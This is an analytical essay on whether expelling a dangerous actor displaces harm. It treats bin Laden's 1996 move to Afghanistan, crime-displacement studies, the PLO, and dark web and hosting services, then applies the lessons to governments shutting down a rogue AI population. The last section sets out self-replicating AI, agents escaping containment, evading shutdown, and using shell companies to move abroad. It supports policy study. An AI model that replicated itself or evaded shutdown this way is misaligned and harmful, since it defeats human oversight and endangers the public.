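Gina Bennett, an analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, wrote the department's warning that bin Laden could prove more dangerous in Afghanistan than in Sudan. Bergen (2021), in *The woman who was the first to warn about Osama bin Laden*, gives the title of her top-secret paper as "Usama bin Ladin: Who's Chasing Whom?" She finished it on 18 July 1996, two months after bin Laden had left Sudan.

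The paper described Afghanistan as an "ideal haven" for bin Laden to run his financial networks and attract support from radicalized Muslims. He had contacts there and in Pakistan, and he blamed the Americans for his expulsion. Keeping him on the move might "inconvenience" him, but he could still support people who wanted to attack American interests.

Years later, in SPYSCAPE's *The Bin Laden Files Part 2*, Bennett recalled worrying that bin Laden had been "rejected twice" and was returning to a place where he had felt victorious. She had also worried that terrorist groups could easily exploit the disorder in Afghanistan. She admitted that she may have been doing "a bit too much personality analysis". Her worry about disorder has held up better than her worry about rejection, since al-Qaeda had chosen the Nairobi embassy as a target long before Sudan expelled bin Laden.

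The State Department's main forecast was right, but some details were wrong. The analysts thought bin Laden's wealth and personal plane let him travel freely, but he had just lost most of his property in Sudan, and the only jet he is known to have owned had crashed in 1994. They also suspected him of a role in the Khobar Towers bombing, which was mainly the work of Saudi Hezbollah. The paper carried a warning, which the State Department kept secret until 2008, that he planned suicide car bombings against American interests in Britain. No such attack happened in the next few years.

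An official who read the paper that July would have had trouble knowing which of its warnings to act on. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but has several conflicting meanings before it. Bennett's sentence about Afghanistan is famous because it came true, while hardly anyone remembers the personal plane.

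A paper written in July could at most have prompted an attempt to get bin Laden out of Jalalabad before the Taliban captured it in September, so it is of little use to critics of the expulsion itself.

Bennett's earlier work is better evidence for the critics. In August 1993 she circulated a classified report that named bin Laden as a donor to militants in places as far apart as Yemen and the United States. A week later, she wrote in a second paper that he had founded a group called "al-Qa'ida" in the 1980s and that Afghan war veterans were training at his base in Sudan. So at least one office in the US government had identified al-Qaeda almost three years before the expulsion, although the CIA's big breakthrough came only afterward. According to Bergen, Bennett called bin Laden a "financier" in her papers because that was what her best evidence supported, though privately she thought he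 was more.

### The case for the expulsion

Officials regarded bin Laden as a financier, so the theory that he would have less influence without his Sudanese businesses was reasonable. His losses in 1996 show that it was partly right.

Officials could have noticed a gap in the theory at the time, because a financier needs banks, couriers and donors more than he needs any particular country. Bennett's July paper made this objection, describing bin Laden's "informal and transnational network of businesses and associates" as resilient. Al-Qaeda's finances were fully understood only later, but officials already knew that bin Laden had supported militants in many countries, so they had reason to doubt that closing his Sudanese companies would stop him.

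Ereli offered a broader defense, saying the aim was "to deny him safe haven, period", to disrupt his activities and to keep him on the run. He added that before 1998 bin Laden was "one of many" threats, and officials did not know how prominent he would become. That last point is fair, but the argument about safe haven is weaker, because expelling someone to a place that welcomes him does not deny him a haven. Bin Laden was on the run for a few months at most, and then he had a better base than before.

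In *Clinton Passed on Killing bin Laden?*, Miller warned against assuming that people in the past had the priorities we have now. Samuel Berger made a similar point about the decision to cancel the 1998 raid, comparing officials to a driver looking forward through a muddy windshield instead of back through a clean mirror. Both were right that nobody should blame officials in May 1996 for failing to foresee the hijackings. It is fairer to ask whether they should have foreseen that bin Laden would find another haven, which required much less information.

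### The case against it

Tom Fitton, the president of Judicial Watch, said the 1996 papers proved that the Clinton administration knew the danger and failed to act. "This is not a case of hindsight being 20/20," he told reporters (*Warning ignored*, The Washington Times, 2006). He was right that analysts had described the danger clearly by July 1996. That supports criticism of the administration's actions after the expulsion, particularly in the first two years, when it paid little attention to bin Laden in its dealings with the Taliban.

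Fitton weakened his case by claiming more than the papers support. He stated as fact that the administration had rebuffed a Sudanese offer to hand over bin Laden, although the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of one. He also blamed the administration's inaction for the 2005 London bombings, which came nine years after the warning about car bombs there.

The legal scholar Ruth Wedgwood wrote in *The law at war* that "we let Osama bin Laden escape our clutches" because the White House was preoccupied with Bosnia, where American troops were enforcing a peace agreement. The United States had very little hold on him, so "clutches" is an overstatement, but her point about attention is strong. The administration had many priorities in 1996, and with limited time it settled for a result it could get quickly and did not have to manage afterwards.

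One way to avoid judging the decision by its outcome is to imagine that it had turned out well. In the fall of 1996, gunmen killed two of the three commanders who had brought bin Laden to Afghanistan. If he had died with them, people would probably remember the expulsion as a clever move that sent a dangerous man into a civil war. But the officials who pressed for it would have known no more than they did, so their decision would have been no wiser.

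By this test, it would be unfair to call the officials reckless for choosing expulsion over a trial that no country was willing to hold. They had tried to arrange custody first, and they had no proof that bin Laden was planning to kill Americans.

The failure to prepare for bin Laden's next haven would have been a mistake even if he had died that fall. Bennett's bureau had followed him since at least 1993, and officials could have asked it where he was likely to go before pressing Sudan to expel him. Nothing in the 9/11 Commission's account suggests that they did. The answer might not have changed the decision, since leaving him in Khartoum also had risks, but it would have given them a reason to approach Pakistan while he was still in Sudan.

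## What studies of displacement have found

By 1996, criminologists had published several research reviews finding that displacement was far from inevitable. Later work has largely confirmed this for police projects aimed at many minor offenders on a few streets. Armed groups and online services can behave very differently. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) lost much of its power when it left Beirut in 1982, but it had a substantial presence there again within about two and a half years. Online drug markets usually recover from a closure within days.

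### Measuring displacement in policing

If the police concentrate on one area and crime there falls, the offenders may simply have moved to the next one. The opposite can also happen. Crime sometimes falls in neighboring streets that the police did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a way to measure both, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

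WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

T is the number of crimes in the target area, D the number in a nearby area where displaced crime would most likely go, and C the number in a control area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the police project. Dividing by C adjusts for general trends, since a fall in the target area means little if crime is falling across the whole city.

Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 100 to 60 and crimes nearby rise from 50 to 60, while the control area stays at 200. The ratio of nearby crimes to control-area crimes rises by 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.30. The same ratio for the target area falls by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.30. The quotient is 0.05 ÷ −0.20, or −0.25, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced. The target area had 40 fewer crimes and the nearby area had 10 more, a net reduction of 30.

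A quotient of −1 means that displacement canceled the whole gain, and a quotient below −1 means that the project made things worse overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. The quotient is meaningful only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, because otherwise there was no gain to displace.

The quotient can also seem more precise than it is. If crimes occur independently, the difference between two counts varies by chance by roughly the square root of their sum, which is about 13 for the target area and 10 for the nearby area. A fall of 40 in the target area is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but a rise of 10 nearby could easily be. If the nearby count had fallen by 10 instead, the quotient would have been +0.25. The police in this example could be confident that they had reduced crime in the target area, but not that any of it had moved.

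Researchers also have to guess where displaced crime would go. If they check too small an area nearby, they may miss crimes that moved further away, and if the area is too large, ordinary fluctuations in crime will hide the displaced ones. Bin Laden moved thousands of kilometers, so a study of the countries around Sudan would have missed him.

### What the reviews found

In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make offenses harder or less rewarding, for example by securing buildings. Researchers had tested for displacement or diffusion in 102 of them, usually in more than one form. Two reviewers independently checked each test for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which also published a table of the results.

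| What might have changed | Number of tests | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

People usually cite the bottom row, in which diffusion is about as common as displacement. That near tie depends on the tests of place, which make up nearly half of the total. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. An evaluator who checked only the neighboring streets would therefore tend to get the most reassuring answer.

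Only 13 of the studies had data suitable for calculating the quotient. In those, any displacement was partial, and diffusion was slightly more likely. In 2012 a review led by Anthony Braga found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies of policing in crime hot spots. Cody Telep and colleagues looked at larger areas in their 2014 review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*. They found 43 studies, could combine only 20 statistically, and concluded that displacement was uncommon there too. The reviews agree, but some drew on the same studies, so they are not fully independent.

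Interviews with offenders help explain why so few move. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something prevented a burglary, only 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity. Some took it as bad luck and gave up for the day. In a later study, people involved in drug dealing and prostitution said they would not move to places that other offenders seemed to control. Moving also means learning the risks of an unfamiliar area, which is often not worth the effort for a petty theft.

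Hardly any of these obstacles applied to bin Laden, who had friends in Afghanistan and donors who could send money there as easily as to Sudan. He was also far more committed than a burglar who gives up when a window is locked.

Another limitation of the quotient is that it counts every crime equally. If the ten extra crimes in the example had been murders and the forty prevented had been burglaries, the quotient would still be −0.25. Robert Barr and Ken Pease's 1990 distinction between benign and malign displacement deals with this problem. Displacement is benign if the overall result is better than what it replaced, as when burglars turn to shoplifting, and malign if the result is worse. Judged by harm, bin Laden's move looked benign for about two years but was probably malign by the fifth year.

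### The PLO leaves Beirut

The PLO, Yasser Arafat's umbrella organization of Palestinian groups, had built an almost autonomous territory in Lebanon by the early 1980s. Israel invaded in June 1982 and surrounded the PLO in west Beirut. After more than two months of fighting, the PLO agreed to leave under an accord that the American envoy Philip Habib had negotiated. French, American and Italian troops oversaw the departure.

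The daily figures in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Situation in the Beirut Area* (1982) add up to 11,124 Palestinians leaving between 21 August and 1 September. Of these, 6,503 went to Syria, 1,095 to South Yemen, 984 to Tunisia, 841 to North Yemen, 588 to Algeria and 488 to Sudan. Smaller groups went to Jordan, Iraq, Greece and Cyprus. In addition, 3,613 soldiers of the mainly Syrian Arab Deterrent Force left by road.

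*Beirut Evacuation Completed Ahead of Schedule* (Facts on File, 1982) gives higher counts of those who went to Syria, about 8,100 according to the Lebanese and 7,400 according to the Israelis. But the three totals, including the Syrian soldiers, are within about 1 percent of one another, so the governments involved knew roughly how many fighters had left and where they had gone. Sudan, by contrast, kept quiet about where bin Laden had gone.

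Some of the PLO's new hosts set limits. Tunisia promised to allow diplomatic but not military activity, according to JTA's *Some 1,600 Terrorists Leave Beirut for South Yemen, Tunisia* (1982), and it housed the fighters in a remote camp. Syria put some of its arrivals in tents in the desert. The PLO was supposed to leave its tanks and artillery to the Lebanese army, but it reportedly gave them to friendly militias instead.

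*Sanctuary and Survival* (Brynen, 1990), a history of the PLO in Lebanon, describes how Israel's invasion destroyed or uprooted many of the organization's hospitals, offices and social services. Israel occupied the south of Lebanon, and Syria had military control over the Palestinian forces that remained in the north and east. Arafat's leadership had less control over its fighters, now scattered across the Middle East. The PLO still had money, diplomatic support and thousands of armed men, but no territory where it could use them freely.

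The PLO's dependence on other governments soon became dangerous. Syria wanted to control the organization and resented Arafat's talks with Jordan. In May 1983 officers in Fatah, Arafat's faction and the PLO's largest, mutinied against him with Syrian and Libyan backing. Syria deported Arafat in June. He returned to Tripoli, in northern Lebanon, where the rebels besieged him, and that December about 4,000 of his loyalists left the country by sea in a second evacuation. Brynen traces the mutiny partly to old disputes over strategy and corruption, but argues that losing its base had made the PLO far more vulnerable to such disputes.

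The PLO's departure from Beirut did not last. Palestinians in the city's refugee camps rearmed to defend themselves, and evacuated fighters gradually returned to their families. By the end of 1984, about 28 months after the last ship left, Lebanese sources were reporting a substantial Palestinian military presence in Beirut. But the PLO had not regained its old freedom. Amal, a Lebanese Shia Muslim militia, attacked the camps with Syrian encouragement, and the fighting killed more than 2,500 people between 1985 and 1987.

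Amal and Hezbollah, a new Shia movement backed by Iran, were among the groups that gained ground after the PLO left. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so they can continue, not for new offenders replacing old ones. The quotient cannot measure replacement, which is also hard to measure in Lebanon because the PLO's departure coincided with an Israeli invasion and a long occupation. Hezbollah probably owed more to the occupation and to Iran than to the gap the PLO had left. Even so, judging the evacuation only by what happened to the PLO would miss much of its effect on Lebanon.

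They would also miss what happened to the civilians the fighters left behind. Arafat had obtained American and Lebanese guarantees for their safety, but the American troops withdrew ten days early, and the French and Italians followed. Within a week, militiamen allied with Israel had killed more than a thousand people in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps.

Losing a haven left both the PLO and al-Qaeda with fewer members or less control over them, and made both more dependent on their new hosts. But the PLO's fighters were spread over many countries, and its most important host was trying to take it over. Bin Laden kept most of his remaining organization together and soon had the Taliban's protection. The accord that moved the PLO also divided it, and the division probably did more lasting damage than the move.

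### Drug markets that refill in days

Bin Laden and his guards and families needed a jet and a friendly airport to move, while an online service can move in hours because it needs only new servers and a way to tell customers where it has gone.

AlphaBay was the largest of the dark web markets, sites that people reach through anonymizing software to buy drugs and other illegal goods. The FBI shut it down in early July 2017 but did not disclose its role. Many users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected users' addresses. They then closed the site and announced the operation.

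Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, studied a third market, Dream Market, which became the new leader. About 20 people a day joined its forum before the closures, and more than 60 did afterwards, with as many as 180 on some days. Of the 220 vendors who registered there in July and August, the researchers traced 131 to the closed markets, using a search engine that linked vendors across markets by username or encryption key. According to the paper's chart, half of the 220 came from AlphaBay alone, 2 percent from Hansa alone and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no visible history.

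Two-thirds of the traced vendors had kept both their name and their key, so they had lost little by moving. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, arrivals from AlphaBay leveled off and the number of apparently new vendors rose. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were old vendors who had abandoned their identities and, with them, their reputations. If so, the Hansa operation, unlike an ordinary closure, made vendors give up their most valuable asset to move.

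This is plausible but far from certain. Some of the vendors without a history may really have been beginners. The near absence of vendors from Hansa is weak evidence of fear, since Hansa had few vendors to begin with. The study also covers only two months, and 220 vendors is a tiny number compared with the more than 40,000 that the US attorney general said had sold on AlphaBay.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin payments to examine 24 closures of dark web markets between 2011 and 2019. Police had raided nine of the markets, and operators had closed the others, mostly to steal their customers' money. Total trade across all markets recovered in a median of three days, though a few slow recoveries raised the average to nine. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users trading on another market was 85 percent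 of the number expected without the closure. About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same market.

The median user who moved had traded about $3,900 in total, compared with about $390 for the median user who did not. If half of a market's users moved and each traded ten times as much as those who quit, 91 percent of the trade would move with them, and anyone who counted only users would wrongly conclude that the closure had stopped half of it.

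### When a site returns but its customers don't

A service can return without fully recovering. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to flood someone else's site or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, after a median of one day. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized 13 domains, and all of those services returned, after a median of two days.

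The seizures harmed particular businesses much more than the market as a whole. The sites that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, even though they looked almost the same and had similar names, and some operators left the business. But attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent after the first wave of seizures and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Customers who couldn't find their old supplier presumably found another one.

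British police had also set up fake booter sites that warned anyone who tried to register. As with Hansa, the aim was to make users distrust the next service they turned to. Discussions on underground forums suggest that the campaign made some users feel less safe, but it did not keep the number of attacks down for long.

### Aeza's new names

On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian "bulletproof hosting" company, which rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints about them. Its customers included groups that steal passwords and hold data for ransom. The sanctions froze its American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it.

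Recorded Future (2025), a security company, tracked Aeza's internet addresses through public registers. Within 24 hours of the announcement, Aeza began moving addresses to a Serbian company registered only hours after it. By 4 July one block of addresses had moved again, to a British company called Hypercore. On 20 July Silent Push, another security company, saw more of Aeza's addresses moving to Hypercore's network, which was ten days old and already had more than 2,100 addresses.

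The United States sanctioned Hypercore as a front company that November (AP, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025). The front therefore had more than four months to operate before the sanctions. Britain and Australia also imposed sanctions, but the European Union did not, according to the investigative outlet VSquare, so Aeza could still do business there.

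Stark Industries, another hosting company, is a similar case. The EU sanctioned it in May 2025, and Recorded Future found that nine days later its owners publicly rebranded it and transferred assets to a Dutch firm.

The transfers show that Aeza kept control of its addresses, but not how many customers it kept. Recorded Future still found malicious software connecting to Aeza's network in 2025, though some of its figures cover the year before the sanctions. Antipov (October 2026) reported in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* that an investigation by the digital rights group Qurium had found Aeza's infrastructure under new names and growth from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses in four years. Most of that period came before the sanctions, so the growth cannot show that they had no effect, but it does suggest that they did not cripple the business.

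Aeza had also kept operating after Russia arrested two of its founders in April 2025, accusing them of helping to run an online drug market. Arresting leaders may achieve much less against an organization whose staff and equipment can work under a new director than it would have in bin Laden's case.

Aeza did depend on one supplier that was harder to replace, the German company aurologic, which connected about half of Aeza's address blocks to the rest of the internet. A British provider had cut Aeza off in 2024, and aurologic had taken its place. Recorded Future argues that such suppliers are in the best position to disrupt these hosting companies, because many of the companies use the same few suppliers. The 2024 switch shows that a company that is cut off can find another supplier, but pressure on a shared supplier would at least still affect the company after it changed its name. By August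 2026 the older hosting companies were in decline and newer, smaller ones were replacing them, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026).

| Case | What recovered | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLO | A substantial armed presence in Beirut | About 28 months | Brynen |
| Al-Qaeda | The ability to carry out a major attack of its own | 27 months at most | 9/11 Commission |
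| Booters, first wave | More than half of the seized sites | Median of 1 day | Vu and colleagues |
| Booters, first wave | Worldwide number of attacks | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Dark web markets | Total trade across all markets | Median of 3 days, average of 9 | ElBahrawy and colleagues |
| Aeza | Addresses moving to a new company | Began within 24 hours | Recorded Future |

The rows measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to who recovered fastest. A website reopening is more like bin Laden's arrival in Jalalabad than like the embassy bombings.

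### Why averages say little about one dangerous actor

Most studies find little displacement. The studies are sound, but they are a poor defense of bin Laden's expulsion, because a policy can work in most cases and still increase total harm. Suppose that police displace 100 offenders. Ninety-nine of them then do one unit less harm each, and the last does 1,000 units more. The policy worked in 99 percent of cases, but total harm rose by 901 units.

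If one displacement in 100 ended badly, a review of 102 independent cases would still have about a 36 percent chance of including no such case. Short follow-up periods make reviews more likely to miss one, since an actor may need years to rebuild and many evaluations of crime prevention stop long before that.

The people in the studies are also a poor guide to someone like bin Laden. Most burglars have little invested in any one crime and no friends abroad who will take them in. The closest comparison in the online research is the heaviest traders on the dark web, who were the most likely to move.

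The averages are good evidence that pressure can work, since offenders do not always turn up somewhere else. They also fit fairly well the followers who left bin Laden around the time of the move, who quit in much the same way as the burglars did. An official who knew the research in 1996 could have predicted that al-Qaeda would shrink, and it did. But the people who followed bin Laden to Afghanistan were those most willing to start again, and the research offered no way to predict what they would do there.

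## Pushing a rogue AI population from one country to another

If one country shut down every copy of a rogue AI system on its territory, copies in other countries could keep running and multiply. The shutdown would probably achieve more at first than expelling bin Laden did, because it would destroy the copies in that country, whereas Sudan let him leave. How long the gain lasted would depend on how much computing power the surviving copies could get elsewhere and on what other governments did. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population outside a laboratory, so any comparison with 1996 is largely inference.

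### What had happened by December 2026

In November 2024 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The leading models at the time could not complete every step. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests in which several models could copy themselves to new computers when told to, and some of the copies could do the same.

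AI companies had meanwhile formally downgraded the risk. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as one of its thresholds for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and later dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic publicly warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," the company added, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

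Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, thought the threat was less novel than it seemed. That is a fair view of how it spreads, since self-copying malware is already routine. Air and colleagues say AI would add the ability to find weaknesses in unfamiliar systems and adapt when defenders respond.

AI agents have already broken out of systems meant to contain them and broken into other people's systems. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, took an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a sign that an escape could be coming soon. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, used the same attack as his main example. Writing on 9 October, he classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". Agents that depend on their developer's computers can do damage, but they are not a self-sustaining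 population because the developer can switch them off.

A small population could already exist unrecognized, because its activity might look like ordinary malware. A large one would use so much computing power that somebody would probably have noticed the bills.

### How governments could lose control

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that governments can restrict training powerful AI systems much more easily than running them. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. But a handful of chips can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

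Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch small groups of chips as well as the big data centers. They also couldn't prove to one another that they had deleted the model, because training creates many copies and somebody may have taken one before monitoring began. Barnett rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could still recover from a lack of deterrence and enforcement.

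Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development. His paper argues about what might happen, since no government has yet tried. He discusses autonomous systems only briefly and accepts that some could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. But his point about deletion is hard to dispute, and it means that after a closure, a government could claim that it had stopped every copy it found, but not that none remained.

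The research institute RAND has studied what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide and threatened humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that one government might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that electromagnetic pulses damaged electronics below. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

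Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and much else, and it might not work, because the network has few central points of failure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the copies, and people would then have to organize to eradicate them without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue copies for computing power or hunt them down. These programs could use whole data centers, while the rogue copies would have to make do with whatever resources they could find. But such programs are speculative and might themselves escape control.

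Vermeer doubted that any of the three would work reliably, but he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so a country might still be able to clear its own territory. He also thought governments that had planned together before a crisis could respond locally and nationally at short notice. A government that closed its own territory to the AI without such a plan would have few other options if copies thrived elsewhere.

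Officials might also disagree about whom they were fighting. In 1996 everyone involved knew who bin Laden was and which country he lived in. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that a rogue AI might have spread too widely for any response to be effective. Exercises are better evidence of how officials would think than of what would work, but a government would have to work out who was responsible before it decided which country to press.

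### Copying compared with moving

Bin Laden left Khartoum when he flew to Jalalabad, but software can be copied to a new country while still running in the old one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that AIs lack bodies and can copy, split, merge and vanish, which makes it hard even to establish which AI caused a particular harm.

| | Bin Laden in 1996 | Rogue AI population | Basis for the claim about AI |
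|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | He left Sudan to reach Afghanistan | Copies could stay behind | Goldstein and Salib |
| Consent | Afghan commanders invited him and protected him | Copies might run without the government's knowledge | Inference from Barnett on untracked chips |
| Resources | Money, fighters, weapons and land for camps | Chips, electricity and money | Barnett on chips; otherwise inference |
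| Proof of departure | Officials could confirm where he had gone | No government could prove that every copy was gone | Barnett |
| Capture | Jailing one man would have removed the leader | Governments would have to disable every copy | Air and colleagues |
| Recovery | About 11 to 21 months | Possibly days or weeks | Inference from online services that moved |

A closure would also differ from an expulsion because it would stop the copies running in a data center rather than move them. The population would then shrink unless new copies started elsewhere. A closure would most resemble Sudan's expulsion if a government announced it so far ahead that the copies had time to spread first, so governments would have good reason to act without warning.

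Whether a government has consented to hosting the copies affects whether the pursuing states could usefully press it. Unlike Sudan, a government that doesn't know copies are running on its territory is not harboring them, and threatening it would achieve little because it would need evidence and technical help. If it then chose to do nothing, it would be in much the same position as Sudan, and would have to weigh the benefit of the copies against the harm from the pressure.

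Bin Laden needed resources, and a rogue AI population would too, so pursuing states could target those resources. Bin Laden lost most of his businesses in Sudan but kept his donors in the Gulf. A rogue population might likewise lose its computers in one country but keep the money to rent others abroad. Large numbers of chips are easier to find than donations. Barnett suggests using satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and supply records to check whether anyone has diverted chips to hidden sites. These methods would not reveal copies running on ovens and television boxes, though models small enough for such devices would probably be much less capable.

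States pursuing a rogue AI population might have one advantage over those pursuing bin Laden in 1996. The CIA needed a defector to explain al-Qaeda, and he knew only part of the organization. If the copies of an AI system were nearly identical, a government that seized one could study it and tell every other government about its weaknesses. This is also inference, and it would not hold if the copies had changed since they spread.

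The analogy is weakest where it depends on bin Laden himself. He had friends from the Afghan war, a reputation among donors and a cause that attracted recruits, none of which helps predict what software would do. Copies of a rogue AI might not even share a goal. The case is a better guide to how governments behave. Washington paid much less attention to bin Laden once he had left Sudan, and governments could easily do the same after successfully driving a rogue AI population out of one country.

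### A company that replicates abroad

In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) described how software could use company law in a similar way. An algorithmic entity is a company or other legal body whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation. Owning property, signing contracts and opening a bank account require a legal identity, which a company has and software lacks.

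Such a company could copy its algorithm into a new company abroad and then dissolve itself at home. The original country's courts might then be unable to reach it. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quotes LoPucki's estimate that forming a company can take as little as an hour and seventy dollars in some places. The algorithm could also keep companies in three countries at once, so that a court order against one or two of them would not affect the third.

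Dissolving the first company would resemble bin Laden's departure, since pursuers would find nothing at the old address. Keeping all three companies would be more like al-Qaeda keeping its cell in Nairobi, which continued to operate regardless of what Sudan did. The legal step is plausible, because the people behind the hosting company Aeza began moving its internet addresses to a newly registered firm within a day of American sanctions.

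LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this. Companies can easily change which country's law governs them, and the governments that register them often cannot tell who controls them. Many governments also compete for registration fees, so strict rules in one country would mostly lead companies to register in a laxer one.

Two other lawyers objected. Shawn Bayern, who first proposed putting software in charge of a company, saw little danger in it because software could already do almost as much with one willing human partner. LoPucki replied that a human partner might have scruples and would fear prison, while an algorithm might have neither scruples nor fear. Matthew Scherer argued that under the American laws Bayern relied on, a company with no members could survive only briefly. Bayern had also suggested having two companies own each other, and LoPucki accepted that version.

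LoPucki makes the stronger argument about deterrence. But the company would protect the software's money and contracts far more than the software itself, which would still need a computer to run on. If the local government agrees, police who find that computer can switch it off, whoever owns the company. The hardest copies to reach would therefore be in countries whose governments refuse to help, whether or not the software has a company.

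### How many copies would survive

A simple model can show what a closure would achieve. It uses these quantities:

- Nᵢ is the number of copies running in country i.
- Kᵢ is the most copies that country i can sustain.
- rᵢ is the rate at which copies multiply there when they have plenty of room.
- sᵢ is the rate at which the authorities or anyone else shuts them down.

In each period the number of copies in a country changes by:

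rᵢNᵢ(1 − Nᵢ/Kᵢ) − sᵢNᵢ

The first part is copying, which slows as the country fills up, and the second is shutdown. Ecologists use much the same equation for animal populations, which suits Perrigo's comparison with invasive species. If copying outpaces shutdown, the number settles where the two parts are equal:

Nᵢ = Kᵢ(1 − sᵢ/rᵢ)

If shutdown is at least as fast as copying, the copies in that country die out.

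Suppose that three countries can sustain 8,000, 500 and 500 copies, and that nobody is shutting any down. The population settles at 9,000. If the first country then shuts copies down faster than they multiply, the population falls by 89 percent but survives, with 1,000 copies in the other two. The table shows what could happen next. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Total | Change from 9,000 |
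|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 8,000 | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | None |
| Country 1 closes | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | −89% |
| Country 2 turns out to have room for 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 | −39% |
| Each copy needs a ninth of the computing power | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | None |
| Country 3 provides chips for 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 | +17% |
| Countries 2 and 3 shut copies down half as fast as they multiply | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 | −94% |

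Officials could easily miss spare capacity in the second country. If copies had only just begun to spread there, it might hold 500 on the day of the closure whether it had enough chips for 500 or 5,000. Officials who counted copies that week would see the same 89 percent fall in either case. But with enough chips for 5,000, copies that doubled every week would grow from 500 to 4,000 in three weeks.

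If running a trained model took less computing power, every country's capacity would rise at once. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Those figures are for training, so they can't be used directly to estimate capacity. But they suggest that a government should not rely for long on any estimate of another country's capacity.

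A protective host could do the most damage. It might supply chips or stop others from switching the copies off. In the example, its help leaves more copies running than before the closure.

Partial efforts in the other countries would reduce the population further but not end it. To eradicate it, every country would have to shut copies down at least as fast as they multiplied. Until then, the first country would have to keep up its own efforts, because a single copy that got back in and doubled every week could grow to more than 8,000 in 13 weeks.

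The number of copies is also a poor measure of harm. Cutting the population from 9,000 to 1,000 would stop a dangerous project that needed 2,000 copies working together, at least until the population recovered, but it might make no difference to a project that needed only 200. The model also leaves out copies in storage, which need no chips until something starts them.

### When displacement would help and when it would harm

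No government has tried to drive out an AI population, so the case for doing it rests on the model and on inference from the 1996 expulsion, except where a source covers a particular point.

Displacement would help most if it left the copies with much less computing power. This seems possible for now because, according to Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centers. He adds that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, so shutting the copies out of the largest countries would probably achieve less each year.

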